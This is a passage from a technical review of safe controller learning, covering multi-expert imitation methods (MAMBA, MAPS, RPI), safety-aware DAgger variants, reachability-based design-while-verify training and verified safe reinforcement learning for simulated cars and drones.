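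It takes only a few lines to prove that the greedy policy is at least as good as every expert in every state. Let k be the best expert in s. Its next action earns r and leads to s', where it will earn V_k(s'), so

f(s) = V_k(s) = E[r + V_k(s')] ≤ E[r + f(s')].

The greedy action makes the right-hand side as large as possible, so the inequality also holds for that action. It holds again in the next state, and in every state after that:

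f(s) ≤ E[r₀ + f(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + r₁ + f(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}].

No reward remains after the last step, so f is zero there, and the final expression is exactly what the greedy policy earns.

A simpler policy, which lets the best expert act in each state, satisfies the same bound. Cheng and colleagues construct cases where it does better than the greedy policy and others where it does worse. They prefer the greedy policy because it improves on the expert even when there is only one, whereas the simpler policy would only copy that expert.

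### How MAMBA collects data and learns

The proof assumes that we know the dynamics and every V_k. MAMBA has to estimate the values from runs, and it repeats four steps:

1. Pick an expert and a switching time at random.
2. Let the learner control the system up to that time ("roll in"), then let the expert finish the run ("roll out").
3. Use the rewards after the switch to update the network that predicts this expert's value.
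4. Let the learner complete a run alone, and adjust it to favour actions that did better than the baseline.

The learner rolls in because it needs good value estimates in the states it visits. This idea comes from DAgger, a 2011 method for the drift problem in imitation learning. In DAgger, the learner gradually takes over control, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each visited state, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The data then include states the learner reaches through its own mistakes.

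In step 4, the score for time t is r_t + f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t), with estimated values in place of f. MAMBA adds up the scores for the current and later time steps, weighting a score i time steps ahead by λⁱ. With λ = 0, only the current score counts, and the learner imitates the greedy policy. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus f(s_t), which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A large λ makes the learner rely less on the value estimates but makes its training signal noisier. Cheng and colleagues used λ = 0.9 in their main experiments.

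The best learner that MAMBA finds in training provably earns, on average, at least the average of f over the starting states, plus the gain from the greedy step, minus several error terms. One error arises if the learner's network cannot represent the greedy policy. Another comes from noise and averages out over many rounds, but systematic errors in the estimated values do not.

The 2020 experiments used four simulated systems: a cart-pole, a double pendulum, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The experts were partly trained networks of uneven quality. The best and worst scored 87 and 9 on the cart-pole, and 1,726 and 1,395 on the half-cheetah. On all four systems, MAMBA beat both plain reinforcement learning and a method that imitates only the best expert. Adding strictly weaker experts helped further, but less on the half-cheetah and the ant, because the same number of runs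 had to cover more value functions.

### Choosing which expert to query

MAMBA chooses which expert to query at random, so it queries a useless expert as often as a good one. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda et al., 2023) replaces the random choice with a rule called MAPS. Several networks predict each expert's value, and their disagreement σ measures the uncertainty. MAPS picks the expert with the highest sum of estimated value and σ. If expert 1 has an estimate of 80 with σ = 5 and expert 2 has an estimate of 75 with σ = 15, the sums are 85 and 90, so MAPS picks expert 2. Running that expert then either confirms that its value is high or lowers its estimate.

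For systems with finitely many states, Liu and colleagues bound how many visits to a state are enough to find the best of K experts there. Ignoring constant factors, K·S visits are enough when the expert is chosen at random, and K + S are enough with MAPS, where S grows as the experts become harder to tell apart. With ten experts and S = 1,000, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,010 visits.

An extension, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to switch. The learner keeps control until it reaches a state where the favoured expert's value is too uncertain, and then the expert takes over. The uncertainty threshold needs careful tuning for each task.

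On a simulated cheetah with a good, a mediocre and a bad expert, MAPS soon queried mostly the good one, while MAMBA kept using all three about equally. On three of four tasks, MAPS got more reward than MAMBA, plain reinforcement learning and the best expert; the exception was a walking robot.

Both methods keep imitating the experts even after the learner outperforms them. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) then introduced RPI, which adds the learner to the set of experts, so f also includes the learner's own value. To choose who finishes a run, RPI compares estimate plus σ for the experts with estimate minus σ for the learner. Suppose the best expert has an estimate of 80 with σ = 5, which gives 85. A learner with an estimate of 88 and σ = 6 gets only 82, so the expert finishes the run. If the learner's estimate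 is 95 with the same σ, it gets 89 and keeps control. In training, RPI also uses the learner's own value wherever the best estimate is too uncertain. Once the learner is better than the experts in every state, RPI becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues tested RPI on eight tasks with three experts each, and it outperformed the other methods on all of them. On the cart-pole it scored 645 with all three experts and below 600 with any single expert. On most tasks with frequent rewards, plain reinforcement learning overtook the pure imitation methods late in training, which supports the decision to stop imitating at some point.

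### Why a high value is no safety guarantee

Suppose expert A gets a reward of 100 in 99% of runs and crashes in the other 1%, for a reward of −500. Its value is 0.99·100 − 0.01·500 = 94. Expert B always gets 90 and never crashes. The baseline f uses A's value because it is higher, so the learner trains to match or beat A. Over 100 runs, A has a 63% chance of crashing at least once.

A bigger crash penalty only lowers the crash rate below which an expert ranks above B. B ranks first if the penalty exceeds 900, but an expert that crashes once in 1,000 runs would still rank above B unless the penalty exceeded 9,900.

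Estimating A's return from sampled runs adds to the problem. With 50 runs, there is a 60% chance that none crashes, and A then appears to earn 100.

The argument about maxima would apply to safety if the reward and the value estimates were right. Suppose a run earns 1 if it ends without a crash and 0 otherwise. V_k(s) is then the probability that expert k finishes safely from s, and by the proof above the greedy policy is at least as likely to finish safely as the best expert. If any expert is certain to be safe from s, so is the greedy policy. This resembles the guarantee of Wang, Huang and Zhu for switching within a union of invariant sets. However, the argument requires exact values, and a network fitted to samples cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 1 from 0.999.

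### When the expert should take over

MAMBA lets an untrained learner take control at the start of its runs. This is harmless in a simulator but may crash a real robot. DAgger has the same weakness. SafeDAgger (2017) trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action will be too far from the expert's, and if so, keeps the expert in control. LazyDAgger (2021) prevents rapid switching by setting a higher threshold for taking control from the learner than for giving it back.

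A learner can act differently from the expert without being in danger. In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) therefore use the state to decide when the expert takes over. Before training, they simulate the expert many times and, for each moment of the run, compute an ellipsoid that should contain the expert's state. These ellipsoids form a tube. The expert might take over when the state is more than 80% of the way from the centre of the tube to its edge, and return control when it is back within 50%. The tube is a statistical estimate, unlike a verifier's over-approximation, and they chose a confidence level of only 80% for it.

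On four simulated tasks, TubeDAgger needed the fewest switches of control, or tied for the fewest, before the learner could solve the task alone. The paper's two tables differ on the size of the effect. For the half-cheetah, one lists 84 switches for TubeDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger, while the other lists 30.5 and 316. The learner's final reward on that task was about 10% lower with TubeDAgger than with LazyDAgger (9,135 against 10,197).

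TubeDAgger's half-cheetah results suggest that its threshold needs tuning for each task, although Lemmel and colleagues present the method as free of such tuning. With a tube built from states alone, the reward was 7,338 for thresholds of 50% and 80%, but −340 for 90% and 100%. The method also needs the time elapsed in the run to compare the state with the right ellipsoid.

The tube shows where the expert usually goes. It is safe only if it avoids the unsafe set, and TubeDAgger can optionally check whether it does. Lemmel and colleagues also describe a check for the finished learner. If a tube that contains the learner's runs with probability p stays inside the expert's tube at every moment, the learner is as safe as the expert with probability p.

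### Pulling the learner towards safe actions

Another group of methods builds constraints into imitation. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) assumes that the expert obeys constraints that nobody has written down. The learner maximises reward while staying close to the demonstrated behaviour, and a multiplier raises the penalty for deviating when the deviation grows too large. This enforces the constraints only softly, because it limits the average difference from the expert and does not rule out individual violations.

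In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) train a drone controller to match both the expert's actions and the rate at which they change with the state. The controller must match them for the worst distribution of states within a set distance of the demonstrated path. The training loss also includes a term for safety. In flight, a separate adaptive controller counters disturbances to keep the drone within that distance of the path.

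A safety term in the loss is traded off against the imitation term. Suppose the expert's action is 2 and only actions up to 1 are safe. Minimising ½(u − 2)² + ½λ(u − 1)², where λ is the weight on safety, gives the action u = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1.1 for λ = 9 and 1.01 for λ = 99. This action is unsafe for every finite λ, and a large λ requires small training steps.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) alternates between the two aims instead. It uses a safety filter, a program that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An action counts as safe if the system can still stay within its limits for ever afterwards. Each round of training takes one step towards the expert's actions, then several steps that pull the network's own actions towards the filter's corrections. In the example, an imitation step might move u from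 1 to 1.5. If each safety step halves the excess over 1, five of them bring u down to 1.016. After training, the network runs without the filter.

Cao and Borrelli prove that the network's actions approach the safe set if the number of safety steps per round keeps growing and each step moves the actions fairly directly towards that set. Under a stricter condition, they also bound the distance from the best safe imitation. Both results apply only to the states in the training data.

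They tested the method on a simulated racing car and collected the data with DAgger. An episode counts as a violation if the car goes outside the track limits or turns more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (a planning optimiser) | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 |
| Expert with the filter running | none | 5.219 |
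| Plain imitation | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 |
| Safety term in the loss, best weight | 21 of 360 (6%) | 5.136 |
| Alternating steps | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 |

Alternating steps cut violations from 15% to 1% without slowing the car. Copying the filtered expert, whose actions are all safe, reduced violations much less. The theorem does not explain the improvement, because its conditions do not hold here. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps. The network uses the same weights for every state, so 88 to 95% of the squared change in its output fell on states that needed no correction.

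Cao and Borrelli traced the effect to the data instead. They trained a new network by plain imitation on the data collected during one run with alternating steps. This network had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for one trained on data from a plain imitation run. The safety steps had changed where the car drove while DAgger was collecting its examples, and the expert's actions in those states were safer to copy.

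All seven violations came from two of the six training runs, so networks trained in the same way had different violation rates, which the 1% average doesn't show. Cao and Borrelli still consider a filter a sensible fallback during operation.

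## Design-while-verify: training on the verifier's reachable sets

COCKTAIL lowers a network's Lipschitz constant, which is meant to make the network easier to verify. Most of the same team soon tried the more direct approach of training on the verifier's output. Wang, Huang and colleagues first circulated this idea in 2021 and gave the first full statement of it in *Design-while-Verify* (2022). A verifier computes the reachable set of the current controller, and a score measures how close that set comes to satisfying the reach-avoid property. Training then changes the controller to improve the score until the verifier proves the property. The method needs only the equations of motion and a verifier, with no experts or recorded data. In late 2025, *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* still described the use of reachability analysis in training as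 relatively underexplored.

### Two ways to score a reachable set

Design-while-verify scores a controller on the whole over-approximation of its reachable set, including the excess states that the verifier adds, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is computed from single runs. Training can therefore improve the score by making the controller behave better or by making it easier to analyse.

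The geometric score has two parts:

- The safety part, d_u, is the shortest distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set. If the two overlap, d_u is minus the size of the overlap.
- The goal part, d_g, is the size of the overlap between the reachable set and the goal set. If they don't overlap, d_g is minus the shortest distance between them.

In Wang and colleagues' cruise control example, the state is the gap between two cars and the speed of the rear car. A gap of 120 or less is unsafe, and the goal is a gap of 145 to 155 at a speed of 39.5 to 40.5. If the smallest gap in the reachable set is 121.5, d_u is 1.5. If the part of the set with a gap below 120 has an area of 3, d_u is −3. If the set's closest point to the goal is a gap of 140 at a speed of 40, d_g is −5. Training maximises d_u + d_g, and both must be positive.

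The goal part favours wide sets. A reachable set that covers the whole goal and extends beyond it on every side gets the highest possible d_g, while a small set well inside the goal gets a lower value.

The second score uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance. Wang and colleagues treat the reachable set at the last time step, the goal set and the unsafe set as uniform distributions. They then minimise

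W(final set, goal set) − W(final set, unsafe set).

On a line, if the final set is [0, 2] and the goal is [5, 6], the probability has to move 4.5 units on average, so the first term is 4.5. This score depends on every point in the sets, whereas the shortest distance depends only on the two closest points.

A good Wasserstein score isn't a proof either. Suppose the goal is [0.5, 1.5]. The interval [0, 2] and the single point 1 are both at distance 0.25 from the goal, but as final sets, only the point lies inside it. The score also measures only the last step. If the system hits an obstacle halfway, the verifier will detect the collision and training will continue, but the score doesn't show how to change the controller to avoid the obstacle.

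Wang and colleagues chose this distance because it is convex, and they derive a bound on how far the controller can be from the best one when training stalls. The bound requires the whole score to be convex in the final distribution. The distance to the goal is convex, but the score subtracts a second convex distance, and the result need not be convex. The bound therefore doesn't hold in general. The safety proof is unaffected because it comes from the verifier, not the score.

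### The training loop

Training starts from random parameters θ, which are the weights of the network or the coefficients of a linear control law. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the reachable set under θ. Stop if it avoids the unsafe set and touches the goal set.
2. Choose a small perturbation p, and run the verifier on the controllers with parameters θ + p and θ − p.
3. Score both reachable sets and divide the difference by 2p, which gives an estimate of the score's slope.
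4. Change θ in the direction that improves the score.

Suppose there is one parameter, p is 0.1, and the geometric score is −0.8 for θ + p and −1.2 for θ − p. The estimated slope is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so θ should increase. With a step length of 0.05, it increases by 0.1. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign in front of the safety slope. That must be a misprint, because it would push the reachable set towards the unsafe states.)

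The team estimates the slope this way because a verifier like ReachNN is a long program with no formula to differentiate. The estimate works with any verifier that outputs a reachable set, but two verifier runs measure the slope in only one direction. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output already has nine parameters, so perturbing each separately would take 18 runs per update.

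### From touching the goal to reaching it

When the loop stops, the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, so safety holds for the entire start set.

The goal half of the property is not yet proved at that point. Suppose the goal is [0, 1] and the computed set at the last step is [0.8, 3]. The two overlap, but the true set might be [1.2, 2.6], in which case no trajectory reaches the goal. Even if some trajectories reach it, others may end outside it, at 2 for example.

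Wang and colleagues therefore run a second search after training. They cut the start set into equal pieces and compute a reachable set for each piece. If a piece's whole reachable set lies inside the goal at some time, every start in that piece provably reaches the goal, and they add the piece to a verified start set. This time may differ between pieces. They then cut the remaining pieces more finely and repeat until the verified set stops growing.

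The final theorem covers only the verified start set, which can be smaller than the original set, as it was in one of the experiments. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is incomplete. Training may fail to find a suitable controller even when one exists, and the verifier may fail to certify a good controller.

### The experiments

They tested the method on three systems and compared it with DDPG and with stochastic value gradients (SVG), a reinforcement learning method that uses a model of the dynamics. Both baselines used a reward for being close to the centre of the goal and far from the centre of the unsafe set.

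The cruise controller is linear and controls a linear system. The other two controllers are neural networks. One steers the Van der Pol oscillator from a small square around (−0.5, 0.5) to a square of side 0.1 around the origin, with an obstacle on the way. The other steers an abstract system with three variables. The simulated rates come from 500 random initial states.

| | Updates | Safe runs (%) | Runs that reach the goal (%) | Verifier's result |
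|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cruise control:** SVG | 401 | 91 | 91 | unsafe |
| DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8 | 99.8 | unknown |
| Design-while-verify | 62–64 | 100 | 100 | proved |
| **Oscillator:** SVG | 388 | 98.2 | 98.2 | unsafe |
| DDPG | 13,700 | 100 | 79.2 | unknown |
| Design-while-verify | 9–12 | 100 | 100 | proved |
| **3D system:** SVG | 295 | 100 | 100 | proved |
| DDPG | 9,000 | 96 | 3.6 | unsafe |
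| Design-while-verify | 6–42 | 100 | 100 | proved |

The oscillator proof covers the whole start square with the Wasserstein score. With the geometric score, it covers 60% of the square, although all simulated runs reached the goal.

The number of updates is a poor measure of computing time. A DDPG update uses a batch of simulated steps, while a design-while-verify update runs a verifier that may take minutes.

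The table also doesn't show whether training on reachable sets makes controllers easier to prove correct. Five of the six baseline controllers failed in some simulated runs, so no verifier could have proved them correct. The sixth, the SVG controller for the 3D system, passed every simulation, and the verifier proved it correct even though it had no special training. The method is meant for controllers that do well in simulation but can't be proved correct, and none of the baselines was like that.

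The tasks are very small. The oscillator starts in a square 0.02 wide, while COCKTAIL's simulations of the same oscillator started anywhere in a square 4 wide, with 40,000 times the area. In the team's first oscillator experiments in 2021, the network had one hidden layer of two neurons, and the proof covered 15 control steps, or 1.5 seconds.

The cruise control task is also unrealistic. In the worst starting state, the gap is 122 units and closes at 12 units per second, and it can shrink by only 2 units before it becomes unsafe. Braking at a constant rate a shrinks the gap by 12²/(2a) units before it stops closing, so the car has to brake at a rate of 36 or more. If the units are metres and seconds, that is more than three and a half times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond what a car's brakes can do. The published set-up gives no limit on braking.

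### What the proofs cost

Multiplying the number of updates by the average time per update gives the approximate training time:

| System and verifier | Time per update (s) | Updates | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, Flow* | 6 | 62–64 | 6 |
| Oscillator, ReachNN | 516 | 9–11 | 77–95 |
| Oscillator, POLAR | 72 | 9–12 | 11–14 |
| 3D system, ReachNN | 195 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| 3D system, POLAR | 23 | 18–42 | 7–16 |

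A more precise verifier should need fewer updates, because its better sets should give better slopes, but each update takes longer. On the oscillator, a tighter setting of ReachNN reduced the number of updates from about nine to seven, but each took 780 seconds, so the total rose from 77 minutes to 91. The 2021 experiments had a similar trade-off, with 55 updates at 86 seconds or 40 at 115 seconds, just under 80 minutes either way. Replacing ReachNN with POLAR, which uses Taylor models, made a much bigger difference than changing the precision.

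A verifier can also be too imprecise for training to work. If its error is so large that it can only place the control input somewhere in the actuator's range, the controllers with θ + p and θ − p get the same reachable set and the same score, even if they behave quite differently. The estimated slope is then zero and can't guide training. The team ran into this problem in 2021, when perturbing a network's parameters no longer changed the computed set, and got around it by splitting the task between a neural controller and a linear one.

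This failure is most likely where the method would be most useful. Over-approximations are loosest for large networks, long horizons and wide start sets. They are also loosest at the start of training, when the controller is untrained.

### Evidence that training helps the proof

Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, provide the comparison that is missing from the first experiments. They found that verifying even a small two-layer network on the same oscillator task took over 100 seconds with either of two leading tools, which they considered too slow for a training loop. Their tool VEL trains short programs instead. One of its oscillator controllers, before training on reachable sets, was:

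if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, then u = 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35; otherwise u = 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71.

The second law pushes the system away from the obstacle, and then the first law brings it to the goal. VEL replaces the hard switch with a smooth blend so that the verifier Flow* can treat the program as a single expression. Verifying the program takes little computation, partly because it has only nine parameters. The two-neuron network of 2021 has the same number, while the networks in Wang and Zhu's comparison mostly have two or three layers of about 20 neurons.

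VEL's loss is the largest violation anywhere in the computed sets. If the goal is [−0.05, 0.05] and the set at the last step is [−0.08, 0.03], the loss is 0.03. When the loss is zero, the whole final set is inside the goal and no earlier set contains an unsafe state. This proves that the controller is safe and reaches the goal, which a positive geometric score does not. VEL estimates the loss's slope from pairs of verifier runs, as design-while-verify does, but averages the estimate over several random perturbations.

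Each program first went through ordinary reinforcement learning. The programs for seven of the 14 test problems then passed verification immediately. The other seven did well in simulation but failed verification because the verifier's reachable sets grew too large. After training on those sets, all seven passed. Training and verification together took 26 seconds for the oscillator and 196 seconds for a cruise control problem.

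Wang and Zhu also proved that the oscillator stays safe for all time. They showed that every trajectory from the start set is in the goal square after six seconds, and that every trajectory from the goal square is back in it after another six, without touching the obstacle in between. The second result can be reapplied every six seconds, which extends the guarantee indefinitely.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) isolates the effect in neural networks. It trains two controllers for a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot, with a loss that penalises the size of the computed reachable sets. The penalty has a weight of 4 for one controller and 0.05 for the other. The simulated trajectories were almost identical, but the computed sets were much tighter for the controller trained with the larger weight. Training can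 therefore favour networks that are easier to prove safe, even when their behaviour is nearly the same.

Their verifier supplies gradients directly, without perturbations. Training on the oscillator took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimates gradients from differences. On the unicycle, the earlier method didn't produce a good controller. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a later verifier of this kind that runs on graphics processors and combines Taylor models with bound propagation.

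### Restricting the network before training

Design-while-verify searches through controllers and checks each one. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) instead first work out which control laws are safe in each part of the state space, then restrict the network to those laws.

The method relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. The input space splits into regions, and in each region the network applies a fixed control law u = Kx + b. Sun and Shoukry divide the state space into cells and the space of possible (K, b) values into blocks. For every pair of a cell and a block, a reachability tool over-approximates the set of states the system can reach in one step from anywhere in the cell under any law in the block. The resulting finite graph covers all networks whose laws fall within the chosen range.

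The next step works backwards from the obstacles, marking a cell unsafe if every block might lead from it into an obstacle or a cell already marked unsafe. This repeats until no more unsafe cells are found. Each remaining cell has at least one block that is certain to keep the system within the remaining cells. These cells form an invariant set, so a controller that always uses such a block is safe for all time.

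Sun and Shoukry train a small network for each cell, by imitation or reinforcement learning, and then project its weights. The projection changes only the output layer, as little as possible, to bring K and b into the permitted block in every region that meets the cell. The regions stay fixed because they depend only on the hidden layers. Since K and b depend linearly on the output weights, the projection is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

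For example, take a cell [0, 1] and a network

u = −1.5x − max(x − 0.5, 0).

The controller's slope is −1.5 on the left half of the cell and −2.5 on the right half. Suppose the permitted block allows slopes from −2 to −1 and any constant term between −1 and 1. The projection changes the weight of the second term from −1 to −0.5, which makes the slope on the right −2. This changes the control input by at most 0.25, at x = 1.

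Unlike a safety term in the loss, the projection guarantees that the final network obeys the constraint. The guarantee covers only safety. Whether the system reaches the goal depends on how well training goes and needs a separate check. If that check fails in one cell, an engineer can retrain only that cell's network. The safety theorem is for a discrete-time model, so it applies only at the sampling instants, whereas the verifiers in design-while-verify also cover the motion between them.

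The team tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, using a planning optimiser as the expert. In one workspace, they used 552 cells and 160 blocks. The analysis took a little over two minutes, collecting the expert's data took six, and training took about eight. They also trained ordinary imitation networks on the same data, the largest with three layers of 128 neurons. For each network, they found starting states from which the robot hit an obstacle. The projected controller avoided the obstacles from the same states. A small physical car with this kind of controller drove several laps of a track without leaving it. The car's analysis included a bounded disturbance to allow for errors in the model.

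Because the graph has to cover the whole state space, it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a test on simple linear systems, the graph for two variables had 69 cells and took less than a second to build, while the graph for ten variables had 17,664 cells and took 2.7 hours. Each added variable doubled the number of cells, but the build time grew faster. Design-while-verify does not need such a grid, since it analyses only the states the current controller can reach from the start set. However, it has to repeat the analysis at every update, and each result applies to only one controller.

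## Verified safe reinforcement learning: extending the proved horizon step by step

Design-while-verify runs the verifier twice for each direction it tests to find out how a reachable set responds to training. A verifier that uses bound propagation doesn't need these repeated runs, because its bounds are formulas in the network's weights, so software can differentiate them. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses such bounds to train controllers that earn a high reward and are provably safe for a set number of steps. The verifier proved these controllers safe for 15 to 80 steps, depending on the problem, but proved controllers from ordinary safe reinforcement learning safe for at most 14.

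### Bounds that come with a slope

If a ReLU neuron has input z = wx − 1, with weight w = 3 and x in [0, 1], then z ranges over [−1, 2], and bound propagation uses the upper line ⅔(z + 1), which equals 2x. For any w above 1, the same construction gives (w − 1)x, so the neuron's output is at most w − 1, and raising w by 0.1 raises this bound by 0.1.

In a full controller, the bound on a future state is a long chain of such expressions. Automatic differentiation, which is standard in training networks, computes the bound's slope with respect to every weight in one backward pass. This takes about as long as a few evaluations of the bound, however many weights there are. Design-while-verify uses a pair of runs for each weight, so a network with 10,000 weights would need 20,000 runs.

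### A loss that includes the worst case

Wu and colleagues model the physical system with a neural network F, which predicts the next state from the current state and the control input. Connecting the controller to F and repeating the pair k times gives one deep network that maps a start state to the state k steps later. The verifier α,β-CROWN takes a box of start states and computes a box that contains every state the system can reach at step k.

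A cost C measures how far that box reaches into the unsafe set. If the unsafe set is the interval [a, b] and the computed box is [l, h], the cost is

C = max(h − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

Suppose the unsafe interval is [2, 3] and the box [l, h] is [1.4, 2.3]. The cost is 0.3 · 1.6 = 0.48. Lowering h reduces it at a rate of 1.6, while raising l reduces it at a rate of only 0.3, so training mainly pulls the upper end of the box down. Once h is 2 or less, the cost is zero.

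The complete training loss is

L = L_safe + λ · L_bound.

L_safe is the usual loss of a safe reinforcement learning method, which favours high reward and penalises violations in simulated runs, so it addresses average behaviour. L_bound addresses the worst case by summing the costs C of the boxes that the verifier computes.

The weight λ is a·L_safe/L_bound, up to a maximum, where a is a constant. If L_safe is 10 and a is 0.5, the bound term contributes 5 to the loss whether L_bound is 2 or 0.1. Without this adjustment, training would put little weight on the last small violations, even though a proof requires removing all of them.

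### Lengthening the horizon

Training on a distant step from the start would not work well. The deep network for 50 steps contains 50 copies of the controller and of F, and each copy loosens the bounds, so the final box may be too large to give useful slopes. Wu and colleagues therefore use a curriculum, in which the task starts easy and gets harder in stages. They take a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and train it to be provably safe at step 1, then at step 2, and so on up to the target K.

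In phase k, the method divides the start region into cells and computes the box at step k for each cell. It splits the region mostly along the variables that the safety limits concern, such as position and angle. It then trains the controller on the cells whose boxes touch the unsafe set, until none are left or it reaches a limit on training rounds. By the end of a phase, the controller has adapted to F in a way that keeps the bounds fairly tight, which makes the next phase easier.

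Training for a later step can make an earlier one unsafe. For example, if a drone starting from some cell narrowly clears an obstacle at step 12, a change that makes step 20 safe may push it into the obstacle at step 12. After each phase, Wu and colleagues therefore store every cell whose box came close to the unsafe set, together with the step at which it did. L_bound includes the cost of each stored cell, which is zero while the cell stays safe and becomes positive as soon as an update makes it unsafe.

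The second part of the method reuses verification results to save time and memory. To bound the states at step 20, the verifier can compute the box at step 15 and treat it as the start region for the last five steps. Training then differentiates through only those five steps. But a box doesn't capture how the state variables depend on each other, and the gradient leaves out how a change in the weights would move the box at step 15.

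Reuse saves a lot of time. For one cell of the lane-following problem, 20 rounds of training on step 20 took 24.8 seconds with reuse and 185.5 seconds without it. For a drone in three dimensions, going from step 5 to step 8 raised the time from 31 to 50 seconds with reuse, and from 31 to 404 seconds without it.

Wu and colleagues also look several steps ahead instead of always adding one step. A controller that is safe at step k may have brought the drone close to an obstacle at high speed, and a small change to the controller then can't prevent the crash at step k + 1. Looking further ahead exposes the problem while the drone still has time to steer away.

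The third part deals with cells that still fail when the verifier checks all K steps at the end. Wu and colleagues group these cells by the limit they violate, for example all cells that might lead to a collision with the same obstacle. They train a copy of the controller for each group and repeat the check. The result is a table that assigns a proved controller to every cell. In operation, the system looks up its start state once and keeps that controller for the whole run, so the proof doesn't have to cover switches between controllers.

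A single controller was enough for lane following. On the other four problems, one controller was provably safe from 99%, 97.6%, 96.9% and, for the three-dimensional drone, 74.7% of the start region. Adding controllers raised all four figures to 100%.

### Five control problems

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two driving problems and three drone problems. In one driving problem, a car has to stay in its lane at a target speed. In the other, it has to reach a target past five moving obstacles. In two of the drone problems, the drone moves only in a vertical plane and has to reach a target past five obstacles, which are fixed in one problem and moving in the other. In the third, the drone flies in three dimensions past fixed obstacles. The baselines are six safe reinforcement learning methods that use penalties, constraints on average violations, barrier functions or estimates of reachability,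 and none of them trains on a verifier's bounds.

The table compares the new method with the best of the six baselines, which may differ between columns. A horizon counts as proved only if the proof covers the entire start region. The safety rates cover full 500-step episodes from 10 million sampled starts. The rewards are averages over ten episodes.

| Problem | State variables | Steps proved: new method | Steps proved: best baseline | Safe starts (%): new method | Safe starts (%): best baseline | Reward: new method | Reward: best baseline |
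|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 100 | 99.9 | 214 | 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 100 | 94.2 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 100 | 99.9 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 100 | 99.7 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 100 | 88.3 | 122 | 145 |

The proved horizon is a harsh measure for the baselines, because it ends as soon as a single cell can't be proved safe. In lane following, the baseline with the highest reward is provably safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the start region, but its proved horizon for the whole region is only seven steps.

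The planar drone with moving obstacles shows the benefit more clearly. Two baselines were safe from 99.7% of the sampled starts, but the verifier could not prove they would stay safe for 50 steps from any part of the start region. With the new method, it proved 50-step safety for the whole region. The design-while-verify experiments had no comparable baselines.

### Training through other verifiers

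Training can also differentiate through the search for a certificate. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, consider polynomial controllers for polynomial dynamics with some unknown constants. While reinforcement learning improves the controller and estimates the constants, an optimiser looks for a barrier or Lyapunov function. If it finds none, it computes the smallest amount c by which it would have to relax the conditions, and training uses the gradient of c to reduce it. For example, take ẋ = x + u with the controller u = −θx and the candidate V = x². V changes at the rate 2(1 − θ)x², which must not be positive. At θ = 0.6 the coefficient is 0.8, so c is 0.8, and it falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 added to θ.

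When c reaches zero, the certificate is valid and has no time horizon. On four test systems, the method found all five certificates that Wang and colleagues looked for, while a search after ordinary training found one. The proofs hold for the estimated constants, which converged to the true values in the experiments but are not guaranteed to do so. The published conditions for the Lyapunov function are also too weak to prove convergence. They require only that V is never negative and never increases, and the constant function V = 0 satisfies both.

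Chaudhury and colleagues, whose experiment on the size of reachable sets showed that training can make a controller easier to verify, train without a reward. Their loss uses only the computed boxes. It pulls the centre of each box towards the goal, penalises overlap with obstacles and keeps the boxes small. They call this relaxed verification, because it uses a fast verifier with loose bounds and trains the controller until those bounds are good enough. For a simple wheeled robot, a linear controller avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its computed boxes overlapped one. With a neural controller, the boxes also avoided the obstacles for all 24 steps to the goal. The method also worked for a drone model with six state variables over 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. All these tests were simulations.

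Shen and Chou built a faster verifier for the same purpose. Conventional Taylor models have a varying number of terms, which makes them poorly suited to graphics processors. Shen and Chou keep only a constant, a linear part, at most one kind of quadratic term and an error interval, so every set has the same format and a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. They also carry the linear part through the neural networks instead of turning it into a box first. In training, they penalise the widths of the reachable sets and gradually lengthen the horizon, much as Wu and colleagues do. They apply the penalty to both the learned dynamics model and the controller.

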